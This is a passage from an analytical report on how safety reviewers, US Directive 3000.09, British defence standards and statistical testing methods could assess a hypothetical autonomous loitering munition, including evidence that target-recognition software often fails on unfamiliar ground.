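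Recording doubts and answering them is a good response to Leveson's criticism in principle, because a reviewer can see whether the team looked for problems. But a team facing a deadline can still record many weak doubts and answer them all. A separate group that gets credit for finding faults would have better incentives.

There is little evidence on how many flaws reviewers catch. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) is based partly on faulty reasoning found in real safety arguments. It confirms that bad arguments get into finished cases, but it does not give the share that a competent reviewer would miss. That share greatly affects how far a clean report can be trusted. Suppose half of all cases contain a serious flaw, and reviewers never raise false alarms. The chance of a serious flaw after a clean report is about 9 per cent if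 the reviewer catches nine flaws in ten, and about 41 per cent if the reviewer catches only three in ten.

### The two American reviews

Under the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials do some of an assessor's work. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

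The military service or agency that wants the weapon submits the request. A working group supports the approvers. Its members come from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff, and all must be federal employees or serving military personnel. This rule keeps the manufacturer out of the group but also excludes outside assessors.

Each review consists of seven checks. Grouped by subject, they compare as follows:

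| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations with the controls, doctrine and training have confirmed this |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps engagements within them, or else stops or consults the operator | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
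| Failure, tampering and cyberattack | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate check | They are adequate, in use and subject to periodic review |
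| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The early checks mostly concern designs and plans, and the later ones concern what the developers have built and demonstrated. This progression is sensible, but its weakness is that the checks on time, area and non-targets, which correspond to two of the munition's most important safety claims, do not appear as separate items before fielding. The directive's general policy still requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that engagements stay within their limits. A careful official would therefore ask for those results as part of the testing, but a hurried one could complete the list without them.

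The testing check requires tests to assess the weapon's performance to a standard that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but it does not specify a result the weapon must achieve.

### Testing, and testing again after changes

Section 3 of the directive applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that need no senior review. It requires verification, validation, developmental and operational testing, repeated cybersecurity tests, and an analysis of unexpected behaviour caused by interactions between parts of the system. For systems with AI, the tests must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This is useful if the munition starts mistaking harvesters for targets, but each correction also weakens some of the evidence from earlier versions.

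After initial operational testing, the programme has to keep collecting data. The retesting that later changes need depends partly on what the directive calls "operating states". The munition might have four: searching, waiting for the operator, attacking and returning. If an update adds a fifth, in which one munition passes a target to another, the new state needs its own tests. An update could also change the permitted moves between states. For example, a munition that used to keep circling while it waited for the operator's answer might now attack after twenty seconds without one. This adds no new state but makes the weapon much more dangerous, and such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

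The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programmes it judges, evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the testing standards. The director also approves operational test plans for major programmes and for others that officials have designated. A cheap munition might fall outside both groups, in which case its own service would still have to test it, but with less outside scrutiny.

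An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Before the 2023 revision, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, argued in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that if every retraining restarted the review, an already formidable barrier could become insurmountable. He suggested that officials approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review.

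The revised text relies on the word "substantially" instead. Teaching the munition to recognise a fourth type of vehicle changes its target set, so a new review is probably necessary. Retraining it on better pictures of the same three types is harder to classify, because its purpose stays the same but the software's errors may change. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by stating precisely what their approval covers, as a safety case states its operating conditions.

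### Exemptions and the munition's path through the flow chart

Four classes of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again with only equipment as targets;
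- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon is exempt from senior review. The munition has no earlier approval to rely on, so the first question is whether it is meant only for semi-autonomous use. Its operator chooses a box on a map and three types of vehicle. Types of vehicle are not a "specific target group", so the software selects the targets and the munition is autonomous. It doesn't qualify as a defensive weapon, because it goes out to look for tanks, and its warhead is both lethal and kinetic. The munition therefore needs senior review.

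If the munition needed human approval before every attack, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt, even with the same airframe, cameras and recognition software. A commander would not then be allowed to turn on autonomous attacks during a war without a new approval, because the directive makes the heads of the combatant commands responsible for preventing this. How well the rule works may depend on whether the manufacturer removed the autonomous mode or only hid it in a menu.

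If a unit instead kept the munitions at a staffed base and launched them, under supervision, only against armoured vehicles storming it, this use would arguably fall under the exemption for local defence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) argues that the exemption is justified because such weapons have existed for decades and the ordinary reviews are sufficient. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and his example is the Phalanx, a gun that has protected ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. Its long record is good evidence about the Phalanx but offers much less reassurance about learned software that has to distinguish tanks from tractors. The exemption, however, depends on how a weapon is used, not on how it recognises targets.

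Horowitz also points out that the senior review begins only after research, prototyping and initial experiments. The company could fly its prototype with a live warhead on a test range without this approval. But once a unit has the prototype available for operational use, the prototype counts as fielded and the review applies.

The directive is less clear about weapons that a company develops with its own money. It requires both reviews for a weapon "to be developed and then fielded by DoD". This could mean that a finished commercial product needs only the review before fielding. In that case, nobody would carry out the separate checks on time, area and non-targets, which are listed only for the earlier review.

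### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set a time limit for a waiver, or require officials to carry out the missed review later. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the "significant loopholes" that the revised policy kept from the 2012 version.

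The waiver covers the approvals and the two lists of checks, but not the testing duties in Section 3 or the legal reviews that the services have to conduct. On paper, a munition with a waiver must still have test results and a legal review, but no senior official has to read them together and decide whether they are good enough. There is a reasonable case for some such clause, since an army under attack may lose more people by waiting than by accepting an uncertain weapon, and the department's second-highest official decides whether to grant the waiver. An expiry date and a compulsory later review would preserve most of the benefit and limit the risk.

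*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. Congress' defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to inform the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The weapon may therefore have been in use for a month before the committees are notified. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver is expected to last.

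### What the checks leave out

Most of the eight claims in the munition's safety case have some counterpart in the directive. The checks on failure cover hazards and resistance to attack, the checks on controls and training cover the operators, and Section 3 covers updates. In one respect the American process is stronger than a safety case alone, because the officials can refuse to let the weapon go ahead, while an assessor may only be able to advise.

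The directive's main omission is that it doesn't require a safety argument. The developers don't have to explain why their evidence satisfies each of the seven checks, or why satisfying all seven makes the weapon acceptably safe. Two competent officials could disagree about the same trial results and have no written reasoning to show them where they differ. The developers also don't have to record defeaters and how they dealt with them, although tests against an enemy who adapts would uncover some.

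The directive also sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements, although the minimum thresholds it calls for may exist inside the department. Without a figure, officials can adjust what they accept to suit the weapon under review. A single limit for all weapons would work poorly, because an error rate that is tolerable over an empty sea could be disastrous near a village. But a programme could set a limit for its own weapon before testing starts, so that the results cannot influence it.

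Finally, the directive does not require officials to publish the evidence, their reasons or even the fact that they approved a weapon.

### What is known about actual reviews

The only public record from the first years of the policy is a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", reported in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It is unclear from this wording whether every weapon was exempt or whether some had waivers. In 2022, Allen wrote that no organisation in the department had even tried to get through the process.

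Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process and was applying it with the rigour set out in the new text, but could say little more because the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of any particular weapon. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The Pentagon then planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026.

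In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote in a briefing that the United States was "not known to currently have" lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. By the March 2026 edition, it had replaced this with a statement that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing such weapons or had already done so. The new wording is compatible with a secret approval, but also with more cautious editing, so it does not establish that a review took place.

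*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to report annually to the congressional defence committees until the end of 2029. Each report must list the weapons that officials have approved or refused, those still under review, and those with waivers. The first was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all relevant earlier periods. The reports must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, but the law does not require publication, and no copy appears to be public. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming about the reviews.

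Some secrecy is justified, because soldiers could die if an enemy learned that the munition needs three kilometres' visibility or which decoys the testers used. That reason hardly applies to annual totals of approvals, refusals and waivers. The totals would show whether the process ever stops a weapon and how often the Pentagon waives review, though not whether the reviews were any good.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

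Both reviews start by checking that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, and according to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. A 2018 government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgment varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

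Flexibility makes sense up to a point. A sailor has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while the munition's operator may have half an hour. Horowitz explains that the policy requires an informed human decision before the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each target. He imagines an air-to-air missile that cannot be recalled after launch and uses recognition software to search for an enemy aircraft. In his view, the commander who authorises the attack and the operator who launches the missile supply the necessary judgment.

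On this reading, the munition could probably pass too, since somebody decides to launch it over a particular box at a particular time. Almost any weapon with a responsible commander might pass, which is a problem for an assessor. A claim that nobody can imagine failing has no defeaters, and evidence can do little to support it. The check would be more useful if each programme had to state what the commander must know before launch. For the munition, this might include a recent survey of the box for civilians and the software's error rate for farm vehicles. The Senate's draft defence bill, as described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would go partway by specifying features such as supervision and a means of stopping the weapon.

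Officials have misunderstood the rule. Allen quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz writes that the directive does not contain those words, and that the omission was intentional. An official who believes that a person checks every target may accept weaker evidence about the recognition software.

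### Whether the hurdle stops the right weapons

Allen presents the lack of applicants before 2022 as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was rigorous. The 2012 version had eleven requirements, each needing considerable evidence, and approval took the signatures of the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries. A service with a poorly tested weapon would have had good reason not to apply. Such deterrence could be valuable because no one has to refuse a colleague's project.

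Horowitz defends the current reviews in almost the opposite way, as a "simple checklist" of rules that every weapon must meet anyway. He thinks misunderstandings of the policy have created needless barriers. Lawfare similarly reports that some leaders in the department took the old review to be a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits, and its advocates expected the flow chart and working group to make the process easier to follow.

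If officials didn't apply because they wrongly thought the weapons were forbidden, the review deterred good proposals as well as bad ones. Others may have kept a human decision in their designs to be exempt from review, which could make a weapon safer or could just add a button that a tired operator always presses. It is impossible to tell from the lack of applicants which explanation is right. Information about refused and withdrawn proposals could help settle this, but only the refusals have to be included in the annual reports to Congress.

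### The British route

In Britain, Defence Standard 00-56 requires the contractor to supply the structured argument that the American process lacks. Projects can appoint an independent safety auditor to examine the argument and its evidence, but a duty holder decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued rules for AI, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*), which supplement the safety case. They apply to AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for using AI safely and ethically, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards.

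For the munition, the advantage of the British method is that an outsider with the file could follow the reasoning and find the weak step. The American method has clearer triggers, because the directive specifies which autonomous weapons must go to which officials and when. The two methods share some weaknesses. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. The ministry doesn't routinely publish safety cases for weapons either, and an auditor whose contract depends on the project may hesitate to delay it. A good system would combine the written argument with senior officials' power to refuse approval, and would pay the assessor from a separate budget.

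### Legal review and the international talks

A safety assessment does not determine whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party, and military lawyers carry out its reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy.

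Article 36 lets each state choose its review method and does not require it to publish the result. Lawyers can rely on data about accuracy and blast for an ordinary shell, but for the munition they need to know how often it confuses tractors with tanks, because the law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. The legal review therefore depends on much of the same evidence as the safety case, and an untested claim about how well the munition recognises targets undermines both. A favourable opinion also depends on how the army expects to use the munition, so approval for open farmland would not justify its use in a town.

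Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. A group of governmental experts has considered proposals for political declarations and for regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 30 countries have called for a ban, which the United States did not support as of March 2026. The experts were still discussing draft text in 2025, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define the weapons. Governments have not agreed on binding rules, so it is still undecided which weapons they would cover and whether states would have to test them to a common standard or show anyone else the results.

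## How much testing is enough

The Pentagon's directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements, so suppose the loitering munition's developers set their own, requiring that fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches end in an unintended engagement. A trial is one flight with an inert warhead over land where tanks, tractors and other vehicles are present.

### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the probability that a use goes wrong. A single trial then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want n to be so large that a munition with a failure probability of p or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

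n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Rounded up, this is 299 flights for a limit of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same numbers.

People call this result "95 per cent confidence", which is easy to misread. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a munition with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. This does not mean that the munition has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

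Small samples provide little evidence of safety. Forty flights without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure probabilities above about 7 per cent. If the claim is about how the system handles tractors, and only six tractors appeared on camera, that limit rises to about 39 per cent.

Good munitions can also fail the test. One that goes wrong once in 2,000 uses has half the permitted failure rate, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only 74 per cent. Sensible developers would therefore plan for some failures. Allowing one raises the total number of flights required for the 1 in 1,000 limit to about 4,740. They have to decide this beforehand. If they plan 2,995 flights and extend the programme only after a failure, a munition exactly at the limit can pass at either stage, which raises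 its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent, but thirty flights over one field on one morning share the same light, weather and perhaps even the same parked tractor. In the extreme case, if 3,000 flights took place over 100 days and all the flights on any one day succeeded or failed together, the developers would have only 100 independent trials, which would support a limit of about 1 in 34.

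More flying doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify after a failure-free run if they doubted that the results were independent. This confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero as the run grew longer, because a very long failure-free run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

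The trials also have to represent actual use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) accepts a simple model of this kind as a starting point only if the safety case argues that they do. An enemy has good reason to make that argument false. Suppose a pattern of mud and tarpaulin always makes the software mistake a lorry for a tank, and appears by chance on one trial flight in 5,000. The developers will probably never see it. If the enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every tenth lorry to waste the attacker's munitions, the failure rate measured in the trials no longer applies. More trials of the same kind would not have helped much, because the enemy picks the cases in which the software does worst.

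Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout testing. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that results from earlier versions of learned software probably can't support a reliability claim, so a team that retrains the munition after flight 2,000 has to start counting again. This applies even to an obvious repair. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards.

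### Rare targets and false alarms

A recognition test usually measures how often the software identifies a given object correctly, but a commander needs to know what share of attacks will hit real targets, which also depends on how common targets are.

Suppose the munitions search an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. The software recognises 95 per cent of targets and mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for targets. It picks out 19 of the 20 targets, along with about 10 of the 980 other objects. About a third of the engagements therefore hit the wrong object, although the software classified almost 99 per cent of the objects correctly. If it mistook 5 per cent of other objects for targets, it would pick out 49 wrong objects alongside the 19 targets, and about 72 per cent of engagements would be mistakes.

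| Targets among 1,000 objects | False alarms | Right objects attacked | Wrong objects attacked | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 68% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 8 | 4% |

The last two rows use the same software as the first. Its share of wrong engagements looks acceptable over a battlefield full of armour but far too high over farmland that most of the tanks have left. To keep wrong engagements to 1 in 100 in the original example, the software would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 5,100. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take about 15,300 encounters with non-targets without a false alarm.

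The developers also have to count false alarms per object. If the munition circles a tractor ten times and each pass carries an independent 1 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is nearly 10 per cent.

Assessors need to count misses and false alarms separately, most obviously because a missed tank wastes a munition, while a false alarm may kill a farmer. Salako and Muhammad add a statistical reason. They compared assessors who knew only that a classifier had made one error with assessors who also knew which kind it was. In one of their examples, the second group needed about a thousand times as many further error-free classifications to regain their earlier confidence. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of error-free classifications was enough. An assessor who lumps the errors together can therefore be far too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious.

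### The classic limits on proof by testing

In the early 1990s, two papers showed that some reliability targets are too high for any test programme to confirm. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing it until it failed once would take about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

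Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a system is to keep working after a failure-free run. If an observer knows only that the system has run for time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent after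 six repairs. They estimated that meeting the one-in-a-billion standard would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The munition's target of 1 in 1,000 is far from this region. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that protects users from the enemy makes simple, conservative design harder. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit when they looked back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). What testing can show depends on the system, the money available and the other evidence. Three thousand flights are expensive but possible. It is harder for the munition's developers to keep the software unchanged for that long and to make the flights resemble a war.

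### Prior evidence

Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by counting what they knew before the first flight. Bayesian methods do this by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with test results. The danger is that someone chooses a convenient prior that is more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method used by Zhao and colleagues, tries to prevent this by asking the assessor for only a little. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the developers want to claim. The method then assumes the worst case compatible with that belief. For a run of clean trials, this means that the munition either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than the limit. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure probability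 is within the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the goal is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, a munition that starts with 90 per cent prior confidence in the goal needs about 830 clean flights to reach 95 per cent confidence in the limit, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary formula. With 50 per cent prior confidence it needs about 3,270, and with 10 per cent about 5,710. The saving comes entirely from the strong prior, and no number of clean flights will support a claim stricter than the goal.

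The prior needs evidence to support it. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method whose n previous products had all succeeded. An assessor who knew nothing else should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90 per cent, the munition's makers would need eight earlier products, built the same way for a similar job, that had all met the goal of 1 in 10,000. Showing that even one of them had met it would have taken tens of thousands of uses. Analysis and verification of the design can also support a prior, but 90 per cent would be hard to defend for a new weapon with learned software.

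A strong prior also gives less protection after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, about self-driving cars with a single fatal accident, the conservative method required 3.9 billion miles, while a standard neutral prior required about 1.15 billion.

The method can carry some evidence across a software update, but the new version still needs more testing. In another example, 69 million miles without a death, together with a strong prior, showed a car to be as safe as a human driver. After an update, an assessor who was 99 per cent sure that the new version was no worse needed another 19 million miles, but one who was 80 per cent sure needed 170 million. The second figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has the strong prior about the car itself, only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

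### Simulation

Simulated trials are much cheaper than live ones. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish fully virtual tests from tests that feed artificial scenes to the real hardware. The second kind checks the actual computer, but the scenes may still lack the glare, vibration and dirt of a real flight.

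To use simulation as evidence about real failure rates, developers have to check it against live trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real robot runs with many simulated ones and still get a valid range for real performance. This approach is promising for measuring common events, such as how often the munition finds a tank.

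Simulation helps much less with rare mistakes. Suppose the developers fly 200 live trials, repeat each one in the simulator and get the same result every time. They then run a million more simulated flights without a failure. The 200 matched pairs are still consistent with the simulator being wrong about up to 1.5 per cent of real flights, so the real failure rate could also be 1.5 per cent. The 200 live flights alone would have supported that figure. Any stronger claim rests on engineering reasons to trust the simulator where nobody has checked it. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point in their 2011 article, that once computers can run millions of tests, the doubt is about the test equipment and whatever decides whether each answer was right.

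Simulation is still the best way to look for failures. One simulated attack on a harvester is a good reason to investigate, even if a million runs without a failure are weak evidence of how often the weapon would fail in the field.

### Narrower conditions and simple limits

Developers can also reduce what they have to prove. If the 1-in-1,000 claim must hold separately in each of twelve combinations of season, light and terrain, they need twelve sets of 2,995 flights, or almost 36,000. Restricting the munition to summer daylight over open farmland reduces this to one set. Restricting it to areas with many tanks and few civilian vehicles would also increase the share of correct engagements, as in the last row of the table. Both benefits depend on commanders and software keeping to the conditions, and on somebody noticing when the conditions change.

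Another option is to base part of the safety claim on something simpler than the learned software. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in small, separate subsystems, which engineers can analyse more easily. Even then, they cite British nuclear guidance against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. On the munition, a separate circuit could disarm the warhead after thirty minutes. If engineers verify the circuit, the flight trials no longer have to provide all the evidence that late attacks don't happen. The circuit would not prevent an attack on a tractor that the munition meets after ten minutes.

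To avoid attacking tractors, the designers might add a second check on each target. If the recognition software and the check each wrongly accept 1 tractor in 100 as a target, together they accept 1 in 10,000, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If the same tractors fool both, the figure stays at 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. The designers would therefore have to test the software and the check together on difficult objects, rather than just multiply their error rates.

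### Learning from early use

Some safety researchers would let a product into service before the evidence for its safety is complete. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for airliners. The evidence at certification only has to support confidence in a small fleet's first six months of flying, and those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes similarly deploying cars whose expected safety is acceptable but considerably uncertain, as long as feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty.

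By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a weapon that has completed 600 trials without failure has a 91 per cent chance of completing the next 60 uses without failure, so a small first batch is much easier to justify than mass fielding. This argument depends on reliable reports of every failure, which are hard to get from a munition that destroys its own camera. If the army counts missing reports as successes, its confidence will grow whether or not the weapon is safe.

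### What six months of trials would support

Suppose the government wants the munition in six months, and the makers can fly five trials a day on twenty days a month. That gives them 600 flights. The table shows the limit they could claim with 95 per cent confidence.

| What happened in the 600 flights | Failure probability per use is below |
|---|---|
| No failures, one version throughout | 1 in 200 |
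| One failure, which the test plan allowed for | about 1 in 127 |
| No failures, but new software after flight 400 | 1 in 67 |
| No failures, but flights on the same day always share a result | about 1 in 41 |
| No failures, and a justified 90 per cent prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 740 |

The first row is the best claim that the flights alone can support, and it covers only that version, in the conditions the makers tested, against the decoys they thought of. If each flight also passed five vehicles that were not targets, the makers would have 3,000 such encounters. If those encounters were independent and produced no false alarms, the makers could claim a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. Even then, about one engagement in twenty could still hit the wrong object in the area with 20 targets among 1,000 objects.

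To reach 1 in 1,000 per use, they would need 2,395 more clean flights, or another two years at the same pace. A government that cannot wait could restrict the munition further or have an operator approve each attack, which would require different evidence. It could also accept the weaker figure. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a less stringent requirement as a social and political decision about risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence supports. The officials would then have to accept that the test results are compatible with 25 unintended engagements if the army launched 5,000 of the munitions.

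## Experiments on recognition software, safety monitors and operators

Six months of flying would test the munition only over the fields its makers chose. Published experiments on similar technology give an assessor some idea of what could go wrong elsewhere. The most useful ones examine recognition in unfamiliar surroundings and whether a simple controller that enforces limits, or a human operator, could contain a recognition error.

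### Recognition on unfamiliar ground

Radar can image vehicles at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Modern neural networks identify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, covering the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin border of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, so a network can learn which ground goes with which vehicle.

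The habit causes errors when the ground changes. A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images from a factory, a town and woodland. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

| Part of the image used | Training settings | New settings |
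|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

In the new settings, removing the background raised the network's accuracy by eight points, but most of its answers were still wrong. A larger radar model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored only 16.8 per cent on whole images from the new settings.

Viewing angle also affects accuracy. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied how steeply the radar looked down at the vehicles. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. The munition's viewing angle changes as it circles and then dives, so its trials would have to cover the dive as well as the search.

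Shaya also gave the network images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. With a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised those few types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had such images. It mostly misidentified them as types it had seen from that angle. If the munition's makers photograph three enemy vehicles from above but farm machinery only from the roadside, the software may become more likely to mistake a harvester for a tank.

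These figures do not predict how well the munition would perform. Shaya's network had to identify the exact model of vehicle, and confusing two models of van would not matter in a weapon that only has to tell tanks from everything else. The change from bare ground to a factory yard is also about as severe as such tests get. In other respects the test was easier than combat, because every image contained exactly one vehicle and the network did not have to find it. The experiment is still strong evidence that a high score on familiar ground is a very poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ground. An assessor could ask the makers to repeat the blanking test on their own images, which would take almost no effort.

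The munition uses cameras, but there is little reason to expect them to avoid the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences within and between sets of infrared drone images, which vary in place, weather, time of day, altitude and sensor. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that detect landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. The programs that did best in familiar conditions were not always the best in new ones, and larger versions were not consistently more robust to new conditions than small ones. A company that chooses recognition software by its score on the home range may therefore choose the wrong program.

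One possible safeguard is a separate check that flags images unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains why such a check has to cover several kinds of change. A camera may start to blur, or a car built for American roads may be used in Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. In the munition, a flagged image could go to the operator instead of triggering an attack. The makers would have to test the check on objects they had not used to design it.

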